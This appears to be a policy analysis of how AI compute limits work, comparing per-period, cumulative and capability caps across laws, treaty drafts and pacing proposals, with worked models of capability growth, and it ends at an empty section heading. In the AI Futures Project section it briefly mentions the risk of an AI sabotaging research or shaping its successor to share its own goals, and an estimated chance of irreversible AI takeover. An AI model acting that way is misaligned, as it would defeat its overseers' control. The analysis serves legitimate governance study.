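# Cumulative and Per-Period Limits on AI Compute When Developers Compete

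## What exactly is limited: compute per year, accumulated compute, or capability?

Compute is the computation that developers use to build and run AI systems. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A modern AI chip can do about a quadrillion of them per second. Building frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, takes a great deal of compute. Governments (alone or by treaty) or groups of companies that want to slow its development can therefore limit compute. The two basic designs are a limit on how much compute each developer uses per year (a flow) and a limit on how much each developer accumulates over time (a stock).

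Regulators are drawn to compute because it is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone with access to data, algorithms or a finished model can copy them cheaply. Chips are physical objects, and large AI projects need thousands of them in data centres that draw a lot of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of firms dominate key steps in chipmaking, and that outsiders can measure computing power fairly easily.

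A developer uses its compute for training, inference and research. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Research is the developer's experiments, including small trial runs and models it never releases. All three use the same chips, so more compute for one leaves less for the others. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, attributes roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to inference and the other half to research and training combined.

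A developer that slows down alone risks losing its lead, because leads at the frontier are short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company could hardly keep a market advantage with a model of fixed capability. Governments face the same problem with foreign rivals, which the economist Li Gan models in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In its scenario, a follower starts six months behind and needs about a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Fitting the model to those assumptions implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than six months, but not indefinitely. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates of any real country. The follower also fears slowing down while the leader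 carries on, so both might prefer a limit that binds both, but they would have to agree on what it measures.

### The limits in symbols

Let c(t) be the rate at which a developer uses compute at time t, in FLOP per year. Unless a rule narrows it, c(t) covers training, inference and research alike. The three compute limits are then:

- A per-period limit: c(t) ≤ q at every moment t. Unused allowance lapses.
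- A fixed cumulative limit: ∫ c(t) dt ≤ Q, where the integral adds up all the compute the developer ever uses, whatever the timing.
- A rising cumulative limit: ∫₀ᵗ c(s) ds ≤ Q(t) at every moment t. The left side is the running total since the rule began, and Q(t) is a ceiling that goes up by a published schedule.

Under a capability limit, the capability F(t) of the developer's best system must satisfy F(t) ≤ M for some maximum M, however much compute the system took.

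Banking and borrowing, two terms from emissions trading, help to compare the compute limits. In an emissions trading scheme, a government caps total emissions and hands out or sells allowances to emit. Banking means saving unused allowances for a later period, and borrowing means using a later period's allowances now. According to ICAP's *Banking and Borrowing* (2023), a briefing from an intergovernmental forum on carbon markets, most established schemes allow banking, and most prohibit or restrict borrowing.

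Now suppose the rising ceiling goes up at a constant rate, so that Q(t) = qt. The comparison with the per-period limit follows directly from the definitions. Write the developer's unused balance as

B(t) = qt − ∫₀ᵗ c(s) ds.

A developer that never exceeds the rate q has used at most qt by time t, so its balance is never negative and it also satisfies the rising cumulative limit. But a developer can satisfy the cumulative limit and still break the per-period limit, for example by using nothing in the first year and 2q in the second. The two rules differ only in that the rising limit allows banking, which means a developer can exceed q by using a balance it saved earlier.

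A fixed cumulative limit of Q = qT, for a rule that runs for T years, is looser still. It requires only that the balance be zero or more at the end. Before then, the balance may fall below zero by any amount, as long as total use stays within Q. Developers can therefore borrow as well as bank, and a developer in a race may want to borrow heavily at the start, which is called front-loading. The rising limit permits every path of compute use that the per-period limit permits, and the fixed limit permits every path that the rising limit permits.

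The annual allowance q doesn't have to be constant. If a regulator let it grow, the matching rising ceiling on accumulated compute would be the sum of the allowances issued so far.

The length of the period affects how freely a developer can time its compute use. Emissions schemes typically set compliance periods of one to three years, and ICAP points out that within a period a company can choose its timing as if banking and borrowing were unlimited. Similarly, if an annual compute limit applies only to the yearly total, a developer may use the whole year's allowance in January. An annual limit is therefore a small fixed cumulative limit that starts again every year, and a limit on a single five-year total is simply a fixed cumulative limit. If the period is only a day, the rule comes very close to the strict c(t) ≤ q.

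Emissions trading already has a mechanism for the rising version. Some schemes put a date on each allowance, and companies can bank or sell the allowance before that date but cannot use it. A regulator could date compute allowances in the same way.

### A worked example

A limit of 2×10²⁶ FLOP a year for five years, checked annually, allows the same total as a cumulative limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer might use only 0.5×10²⁶ FLOP in the first year, perhaps because its data centre opened late.

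Under the per-period limit, the developer may use only 2×10²⁶ in year two, because the 1.5×10²⁶ it left unused in year one does not carry over. Even if it uses its full allowance every year from then on, its five-year total will be 8.5×10²⁶.

If the cumulative limit rises by 2×10²⁶ a year, it reaches 4×10²⁶ at the end of year two. The developer has already used 0.5×10²⁶, so it may use 3.5×10²⁶ in year two. If it does, it has caught up with the schedule and can then use 2×10²⁶ a year, reaching the full 10²⁷ by the end.

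Under the fixed cumulative limit it may use 9.5×10²⁶ in year two, nearly five times what the per-period limit permits. It would then have nothing left for years three to five.

The rules also differ after year five. A regulator can renew a per-period limit indefinitely, which lets the developer's total compute grow without bound. If Q is the most compute a developer may ever use, the fixed limit eventually bars the developer from using any more.

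### Four quantities that people call a stock

So far "accumulated" has meant the running total of a developer's compute. Proposals to limit AI also apply the idea to other quantities. The essay *AI breakout time*, which discusses how to make a pause enforceable, lists several possible limits: freezing capability at its present level, forbidding progress past a dangerous level, capping the chips that one entity may hold, and capping the compute in one training run. In practice, a limit on one of these quantities can leave the others free to grow.

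| What accumulates | Unit | What a cap on it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train one model | FLOP per model | The number of models, the experiments behind them, and inference |
| Compute used by one developer across all its work | FLOP per developer | The timing of use |
| Installed chips | Chips, or their combined FLOP per second | How many years the chips run, and so the running total |
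| Capability | Score on tests or on an index | The compute and chips behind the best system |

Most legal thresholds apply to compute per model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) calls this "cumulative compute" because it adds up the operations over all the stages of one model's training. The count restarts at zero for the next model, so a developer under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per model could train ten models just below the cap and use almost 10²⁷ FLOP in total.

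It also misses most of what a developer spends on research and development (R&D) compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The final runs' shares of actual FLOP may well be higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Final-run compute and total R&D compute spending can also move in opposite directions. The final run of OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than that of its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, while the company's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

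Researchers disagree about how much of the surrounding work to count as part of one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count the whole project, including discarded versions and any teacher model whose outputs trained the final one. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct development cost of under $6 million left out the stronger model it learned from. Erben and colleagues would count only computation that feeds directly into the model's parameters, which excludes, for instance, most generation of synthetic training data. The wider count is harder to game, but it is sometimes unclear what to include, since a company's basic research may serve many models.

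Measuring compute per developer avoids the problem of assigning work to models, and it is the quantity that c(t) and its integral describe. A rule must still define what counts as one developer. Casper and colleagues treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, since otherwise partners could split a project and each stay below the limit. The rule must also specify whether inference counts. If it does, a developer that splits its compute evenly between inference and research and training, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, would have about 10²⁶ FLOP a year for research and training under a limit of 2×10²⁶. Serving more customers would reduce that amount.

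### Why a cap on chips works like a per-period limit

Installed chips are a stock in the ordinary sense. They sit in data centres, and a developer can add to them over time. What they produce is a flow. Erben and colleagues give the standard conversion:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format most common for training. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds. So 100,000 such chips at 40% utilisation give

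100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15×10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP a year.

A cap of 100,000 chips is therefore both a stock limit on hardware and a per-period limit on use, with q of about 1.3×10²⁷. The per-period limit is strict because owners cannot save a chip's idle hours for later. The cap does not limit accumulated compute, because the same chips can run again next year for as long as they last.

The conversion from chips to FLOP per year is rough because utilisation in training language models typically ranges from 20% to 60%, so the same chips can deliver anywhere from 0.6×10²⁷ to 1.9×10²⁷ FLOP a year. Switching to a less precise number format can also double the peak speed. Newer chips are faster, so a cap on the number of chips loosens as hardware improves. A cap in FLOP per second, or in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the hardware's performance), avoids that last problem.

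Some proposals limit both total training compute and processing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of proposed international agreements, includes one that would cap training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP and processing speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Hardware at the speed limit would reach the compute limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, if it ran at its full rated speed.

The number of chips a developer has also determines how much the choice between the compute limits matters in the worked example. To use its remaining 9.5×10²⁶ FLOP in year two, the developer needs about 75,000 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation. With 20,000 it can use only about 2.5×10²⁶, and being allowed to borrow doesn't help it. Large developers have far more than 75,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of roughly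 1.25 to 2.2 million. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would use up the example's five-year budget in about 17 days.

A chip cap must specify whether it counts the chips a developer owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. A cap on ownership would mainly restrict the cloud companies, and a developer could stay within it while renting ever more capacity. To limit c(t) for each developer, the cap has to cover the chips the developer uses.

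### Capability as a stock

Capability is closer to what worries people than any count of operations. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, describes a cap on the capability of the models that companies use for AI research. It treats this cap, like the other limits it lists, as an imperfect proxy for lowering risk.

Capability has no natural unit, so models of AI progress use an index. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lets F run from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. F grows at the rate

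dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the developer's total computing capacity, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is how much AI helps with AI research, which increases as models improve. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to compute. At Gan's value of one half, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. A capability limit stops F at M. A regulator could instead limit how much F may rise each month, which would be a per-period limit on capability.

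In this model F can stay constant while K keeps growing. A capability limit with no limit on hardware therefore lets developers build up computing capacity to use when the limit ends, which works much like banking even if the rule has no provision for it. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and a developer at full speed puts half of it into capability research. If the developer holds capability constant for a year, its computing capacity quadruples, and it then needs only one eighth of that capacity to follow the original path a year late. If it puts in half, as before, it moves along the path faster than it would have without the pause and recovers some of the lost time.

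## Which laws and proposals limit a stock, and which a flow?

Several laws already count compute, and researchers have drafted many rules that would cap it. These laws and proposals differ in what they count, over what period, whether the count belongs to a model or to a developer, and whether crossing the line is illegal or only brings extra duties. The existing laws and most draft treaties count a stock, the compute behind one model. Proposals for slowing companies down gradually mostly limit a flow, usually for each company. None of these laws or proposals sets a lifetime ceiling on one developer's total compute, which is the fixed cumulative limit defined above.

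### Laws that count compute but do not cap it

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models and could therefore pose a systemic risk. As Erben and colleagues set out, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. The threshold doesn't stop the provider from training the model, or from training another just as large a month later.

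Erben and colleagues consider training compute a good trigger because it correlates with capability, companies can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall on the companies with the most resources. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, so Erben and colleagues advise using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to mark a fixed level of capability. A threshold used this way would have to rise as the leading models use more compute, whereas a ceiling meant to hold capability down would have to fall as algorithms improve.

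Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the same kind of count with a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) in the count. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither sets a maximum or adds up compute across a developer's models.

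### Treaty ceilings on single training runs

The same count becomes a real limit if a treaty bans training above it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one international facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Everyone else would be banned from training runs above a set amount of compute, and they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs. They also sketch a version with two thresholds, with audits and reporting above the lower one and a ban above the higher one.

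Hausenloy and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone builds them, so they cannot rely on tests of finished models. They would limit compute instead, both for the practical advantages described earlier and because every AI architecture needs it. MAGIC is a stock limit on each model, which they would lower over time because they expect algorithms to become more efficient. The limit would not apply to the consortium itself, which could train larger models as its safety research allowed.

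The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the text of a possible treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Without that lower ceiling, a company could improve a large model from before the treaty with almost 10²⁴ FLOP of new training.

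These ceilings are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what they would permit. They chose low ceilings because, they argue, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and a ceiling that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. After that point, a treaty would have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

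The draft supports its stock limit with a limit on hardware. Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A secret training run on 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed, and about five at 40% utilisation. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because capability could otherwise keep rising through algorithms alone.

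Neither the ceiling nor the research ban limits how much compute a developer uses in total. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how long governments will be able to restrain AI, uses the MIRI draft as its model. It states that inference on existing systems would remain legal because those systems are not catastrophically dangerous. A company could therefore run its old models on monitored chips for decades, and its total compute use would grow without limit even if it used less than 10²⁴ FLOP to create each new model.

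Proposals of this type set ceilings that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals, four of which specify a number. Their strict ceilings are 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The two with the highest ceiling also limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

The higher speed limit comes from the proposal mentioned earlier, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), and applies to running an AI system. The proposal's training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP also counts compute spent on earlier models that a model builds on. A fine-tuned model's total includes all the compute of the model it started from, and the total for a distilled model (one that learns from a larger model's outputs) includes the larger model's compute. If a developer spent 6×10²⁶ FLOP on a base model and 5×10²⁶ on improving it, the result would be over the ceiling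 even though neither step was. This is closer to a cumulative limit than a count that restarts with each run. But discarded trial models don't count, so a developer could run as many of those as it could afford.

### Limits per company and per year

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses "FLOP cap" to mean a limit on the operations a developer may perform in a period, rather than on its hardware. Felipe Calero gives a detailed plan for an annual FLOP cap in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* He would set a hard cap on the compute each company uses for research and development (R&D) in a year. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises with their R&D compute, with a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. He would also cap the compute in any single training run. Companies could get a higher R&D cap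 by presenting an approved safety case, a structured argument that they can manage faster progress safely.

Calero targets R&D compute because he thinks most algorithmic progress comes from it, and because final training runs use only about a tenth of it. He prefers a cap for harms that may arrive suddenly, such as losing control of an AI system, and a tax for harms that grow smoothly, such as social disruption. The ceiling on single runs stops companies from putting a whole year's R&D compute into one model. At that ratio, doing so would let a company train a model on roughly ten times the usual amount without increasing its total compute. The plan therefore combines a per-period limit for each company with a stock limit for each model, and it does not cap inference.

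Calero prefers gradual limits to a short pause because he thinks safety research should achieve most when AI is close enough to the dangerous level for researchers to study the problem directly, but not yet there. A six-month pause well before that critical period delays everything by six months at most. Chips and algorithms improve in the meantime, so capability may then grow faster than usual and shorten the critical period. A limit that lets capability rise slowly through it would give researchers more time. The argument depends on regulators recognising this period, and Calero concedes that they may not know when they are in it. He concludes that they should be able to tighten or loosen the cap as evidence comes in.

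Governments could also apply a per-period limit further up the supply chain, with a quota on the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Two of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include caps on chip production. An annual quota limits the flow of new chips, so the number of installed chips continues to rise. Suppose N chips exist at the start, factories add n a year, and each chip performs r operations a year. If no chips wear out, compute per year after t years is

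r(N + nt),

and the running total is

r(Nt + nt²/2).

Even a strict production quota therefore lets the running total of compute grow faster and faster until old chips start to fail. The quota does slow this growth, which gives safety research some time to catch up. But it would also raise prices for every user of AI chips, discourage investment in new factories, and leave the market to decide which developers get the chips. A government could instead buy the chips at market prices and release them gradually. That would keep the factories busy, but it would cost a lot and give officials great power over the industry.

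### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project has drafted four options for a US law, ordered by how much preparation they need. Auditors with deep access to the companies would enforce them.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies could run existing models for customers but could not improve their most capable models, including internal ones. In practice they might have to spend all their compute on serving customers or leave it idle. During a pause, a stock limit and a flow limit are the same, because allowing no capability gain in any period caps capability at its present level. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce a rule that allows some training. It also warns that companies might produce training data for use after the pause.

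The next option would require a company to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The customer share lets companies keep earning money. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would require companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

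This per-period limit is relative, so the compute that 5% represents grows whenever the company adds chips. We can derive a rough estimate of the effect from Gan's equation in the previous section by holding capability fixed. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share is 10%. An unrestricted developer in Gan's scenario uses 50%. Research speed there depends on the square root of compute, so cutting the share to a fifth divides the speed by √5, or about 2.2. If total compute doubles every six months, it grows fivefold in about 14 months, and the company's effective research compute is then back to its level before the limit. This suggests that a regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep raising the minimum shares or limit hardware too. The AI Futures Project proposes to measure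 capability regularly and adjust the shares.

As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could face a limit on which models they use for AI research. The group's best guess is that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier should qualify. This would cap the capability of research tools at whatever level the company had reached nine months earlier, without limiting the compute it uses or the capability of its best system. The rule would matter most if AI were greatly speeding up AI research, since the tools would then lag far behind the newest models. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. The group also likes that it would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its own goals.

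The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's activities, and the company would have to keep it below a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. The group derives this number from an example in which progress at full speed would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that comes to roughly 1% per company per month.

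A monthly risk limit is a flow limit in the strict sense, and it does not cap total risk. For illustration, if three companies each ran an independent risk of exactly 1% a month, the combined chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months and 84% after five years. The total depends on how long the dangerous period lasts as well as on the monthly maximum.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best of the four if assessors do their job well. Constant compute shares would add most of their extra time early, when AI systems are less capable. The group thinks extra time is most valuable late, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help with safety research. A risk limit would also reward a company for choosing a safer method. But estimates of existential risk depend on judgement, so companies could try to influence them and a hostile government could use them against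 companies it disliked. Compute shares are harder to manipulate or misuse in these ways, because they are the same for everyone and auditors can check them against records.

### Tradable allowances

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, adapt emissions trading to AI. Each year a public body would give large AI companies free allowances for the electricity they use on inference. Companies could trade the allowances and bank any surplus. The scheme would exempt training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping all compute would damage research. They want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help smaller companies, which could sell their spare allowances. They did not design the scheme to prevent catastrophes.

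Their mathematical result concerns one company in one year. Let x be the FLOP it uses for inference and a the cost of each FLOP. More compute improves the product, but with diminishing returns, which they represent by a penalty of x⁻ᵏ with k > 0. Without regulation the company maximises

u(x) = −x⁻ᵏ − ax,

and the best choice is x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now suppose that the company's allowances cover F operations and that it can buy or sell allowances at a price b per FLOP. It will sell whatever it doesn't need, which is F − x, or buy the shortfall if that number is negative. Its problem becomes

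u(x) = −x⁻ᵏ − ax + b(F − x),

and the best choice falls to x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

Since b is positive, the company uses fewer FLOP than before. Each FLOP it uses now costs it the price of an allowance it could have sold. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, for example, its use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

In this model, the number of allowances F that a company receives doesn't affect how much it computes. A larger allocation makes the company richer, but a tax of b per FLOP would have the same effect on use. Bornstein and Bedi take the allowance price as given, so they prove that a positive price reduces use but don't show what price a given cap would produce. If a regulator handed out more allowances than companies wanted, the price could fall to zero, and use would then not be reduced.

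That could well happen under their allocation rule. A company would receive allowances equal to its output, measured in FLOP, times a benchmark for electricity per FLOP, times an adjustment factor. With an adjustment factor of one, a company that exactly meets the benchmark receives enough allowances to cover all its FLOP. If the output figure is based on recent use, as in the EU emissions scheme they cite, a company that expands earns more allowances later. The scheme puts pressure on inefficient companies, but the total number of allowances can grow with the industry unless the regulator tightens the benchmark fast enough.

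Because companies can bank allowances, the scheme sets a rising cumulative limit for the group, although it counts electricity rather than compute. It also tends to have the opposite effect to the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, which would move compute from research to customers. A limit on inference alone could free chips for training. A scheme meant to slow frontier development would have to cover research and training, and Calero doubts that trading would suit it. He argues that a FLOP of frontier research is more dangerous than a FLOP in a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a company emits it.

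### Holding capability at a fixed level

The AI Futures Project's international proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, goes further than its options for the United States. It would limit capability, with countries holding AI at roughly the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040.

The group argues for a later and longer international limit partly because it would gain more time. If the United States halted alone, it would gain only about a year, which is how long the group thinks China would need to catch up. An agreement that binds all the leading countries could gain years and possibly decades. Holding AI at the level of top experts would also provide the extra time when the group values it most, once AI systems can contribute to safety research and governance. Compute would meanwhile build up outside capability research, so the agreement would need some protection against a sudden collapse.

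The table sorts all these designs. "Stock per model" means the count restarts with each new model, except where a model inherits compute from earlier ones.

| Law or proposal | What it counts | Period | Applies to | Effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, 10²⁵ FLOP | Whole training | Each model | Duties | Stock per model, no cap |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Training compute, 10²⁶ operations | Whole training | Each model | Duties | Stock per model, no cap |
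| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP at first | Whole training | Each run outside the consortium | Ban | Stock per model |
| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Training compute, 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training) | Whole training | Each run | Ban | Stock per model |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training compute, 10²⁷ FLOP, and running speed, 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Whole training; every moment | Each model | Ban | Stock per model, plus a speed limit |
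| Calero | R&D compute, with a ceiling on single runs | Year | Each company | Tax, then ban | Per-period limit, plus stock per model |
| Chip-production quota | New AI chips | Year | Chip factories | Ban | Per-period limit on hardware |
| AI Futures Project, pause | Gains in frontier capability | While it lasts | Each company | Ban | Per-period limit of zero |
| AI Futures Project, minimum shares | Share of compute, 70% customers and 25% safety | Continuous | Each company | Binding minimum | Relative per-period limit |
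| AI Futures Project, lag | Age of models used for research, 9 months | Continuous | Each company | Ban on newer models | Moving capability limit |
| AI Futures Project, risk cap | Estimated existential risk, about 1% | Month | Each company | Binding maximum | Per-period limit on risk |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Electricity for inference | Year, with banking | Large companies, who can trade | Penalty | Rising cumulative limit |
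| Plan A | Capability, at the level of top experts | 2035 to 2040 | All developers | Ban | Capability limit |

### What governments have adopted so far

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have adopted a binding cap on AI developers' compute or capability. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. But political interest has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

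The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined that request and found the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy. IFP would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that research into safety work or products based on existing AI. Such a threshold changes how a company uses its resources but doesn't limit their total. IFP adds that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Its 23 near-term recommendations are preparatory, such as more transparency from companies and better technology for verifying what chips do. IFP is cautious because advanced AI could bring large benefits, including new medicines, and because there is still little evidence on how much automated research will speed up progress.

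IFP also fears that politicians will impose cruder measures if no better ones are ready, and it points to a recent proposal to ban AI data centres. A ban on new data centres would hold down the number of installed chips, so it would work like a per-period limit on compute, though a loose one, because companies could still replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings. Calero opposes such bans because they would restrict the use of AI as much as its development, and would also restrict specialised scientific systems that pose little risk.

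## Does a limit on accumulated compute also limit capability?

Most of these rules use compute as a stand-in for capability. How well that works depends on how much capability a developer can get from a given amount of compute, which depends heavily on how fast the developer uses it. The simplest case is a developer with no rivals and nobody to copy from.

### What a fixed budget buys

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how long such a developer takes to get from F = 0 to F = 1 on the capability index described earlier. The calculation uses the same equation:

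dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

As before, xK is research compute, ε is one half, total compute doubles every six months, and at full speed half of it goes to capability research. Research productivity φ(F) rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1.

At full speed the developer needs 18 months to climb the index, and the first half takes 15 of them. The 18 months is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Gan assumes the other values and then scales φ so that the total comes to 18 months.

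To see what a budget does, divide both sides by φ(F) and add up over time:

∫ dF/φ(F) = ∫ (xK)^ε dt.

The left side depends only on the capability reached. We call the right side research input, R. Each level of capability therefore requires a fixed amount of R, and a cumulative limit affects capability only through the amount of R a developer can get from the compute it allows.

Suppose the limit allows a total of Q in research compute, and the developer spends it evenly over T months. It uses Q/T a month, so

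R = T × (Q/T)^ε = Q^ε × T^(1−ε).

With ε at one half, R is the square root of Q times T, so doubling the time raises R exactly as much as doubling the budget. Research compute has diminishing returns within any one month, so a given budget achieves more when it is used slowly. For a given Q and T, using compute at an even rate achieves the most.

Gan doesn't apply the equation to a budget, but the numbers follow from the published values. Take the research compute that the developer uses per month at the start as one unit. Reaching F = 1 requires R of about 31.7, and lower levels follow from

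1 − 10^(−F) = 0.9 × R/31.7.

Suppose the developer now has a budget of 30 units, enough for 30 months at its initial rate of research compute. At full speed, its compute use keeps doubling, so the budget runs out after about 13 months, when F is about 0.34. If it instead uses one unit a month for 30 months, F reaches about 0.83. However, the slower approach leaves it behind at first, with F at only about 0.20 in month 13, and it doesn't catch up until month 19. A developer with rivals may therefore use its budget quickly even though it ends up less capable.

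If the slow spender takes slightly longer, spreading the same 30 units over 33.4 months, it reaches F = 1. With half the budget, it would take about 67 months. In this model, a cumulative limit with no end date doesn't cap capability, because a developer with any budget above zero can eventually reach any level on the index.

A compute budget with an end date does cap capability. If the rule lasts 30 months and allows 30 units, no developer can exceed a capability of 0.83. A per-period limit of one unit a month gives the same maximum after 30 months, as does a cumulative limit that rises by one unit a month. For a lone developer, the three limits differ in how quickly it can progress early on and how much of its budget it can waste.

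These results all depend on ε, which nobody has measured for frontier developers. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε, resetting φ each time so that full speed still takes 18 months.

| ε | F after spending 30 units at full speed (13 months) | F after spending 30 units evenly (30 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If ε were 1, timing wouldn't matter, and a limit on accumulated compute would be equivalent to a limit on capability. The further ε falls below 1, the less closely the two limits correspond.

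The equation probably overstates how much progress a developer can make by using compute very slowly. It has no minimum scale, so it implies that a research programme can work with a small amount of compute spread over decades. Some methods may only prove useful in large experiments, and a developer with little compute per year would wait years for each one.

### Limits per month in the same model

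In this model, per-period limits delay when the developer reaches F = 1 but never prevent it. The length of the delay depends on whether the limit is a share of compute or a fixed amount.

Gan derives a formula for a constant research share x:

e^(γT) = 1 + (0.5/x)^ε × (e^(18γ) − 1),

where γ is the monthly growth rate of (xK)^ε, which doubles every 12 months. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival only from 18 to 22.1 months. To gain a full year, the share has to fall to 7.7%. The delay is small because total compute grows eightfold in 18 months, and a quarter of a much larger total is still a lot of research.

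If a regulator instead froze research compute at its initial level of one unit a month, the developer would need about 32 months. The freeze would take nothing from the developer on the first day, but by month 30 its total capacity would have grown 32-fold, and the frozen amount would be about 1.6% of it.

The table compares these rules. The dates for constant shares come from Gan. The other dates and the entire last column follow from the same equation.

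| Rule | Months to reach F = 1 | Research compute used by then (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18 | 61 |
| Research share of 25% | 22.1 | 51 |
| Research share of 7.7% | 30 | 41 |
| Research compute frozen at its initial level | 31.7 | 32 |
| Frozen at half that level | 44.8 | 22 |
| Budget of 30 units, spent evenly | 33.4 | 30 |
| Budget of 30 units, spent at full speed | Never (stops at F = 0.34) | 30 |

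The more slowly a developer accumulates compute, the less it needs to reach a given capability. A regulator who tracked only the running total could see that a developer had used a third as much compute as an unrestricted one and wrongly conclude that it was far less capable, when it had reached the same capability at a later date.

Gan notes another weakness of shares. The model takes the growth of compute as given, but a developer limited to a share could regain its speed by buying more chips, which would not work under a frozen amount.

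### How fast better algorithms loosen a limit

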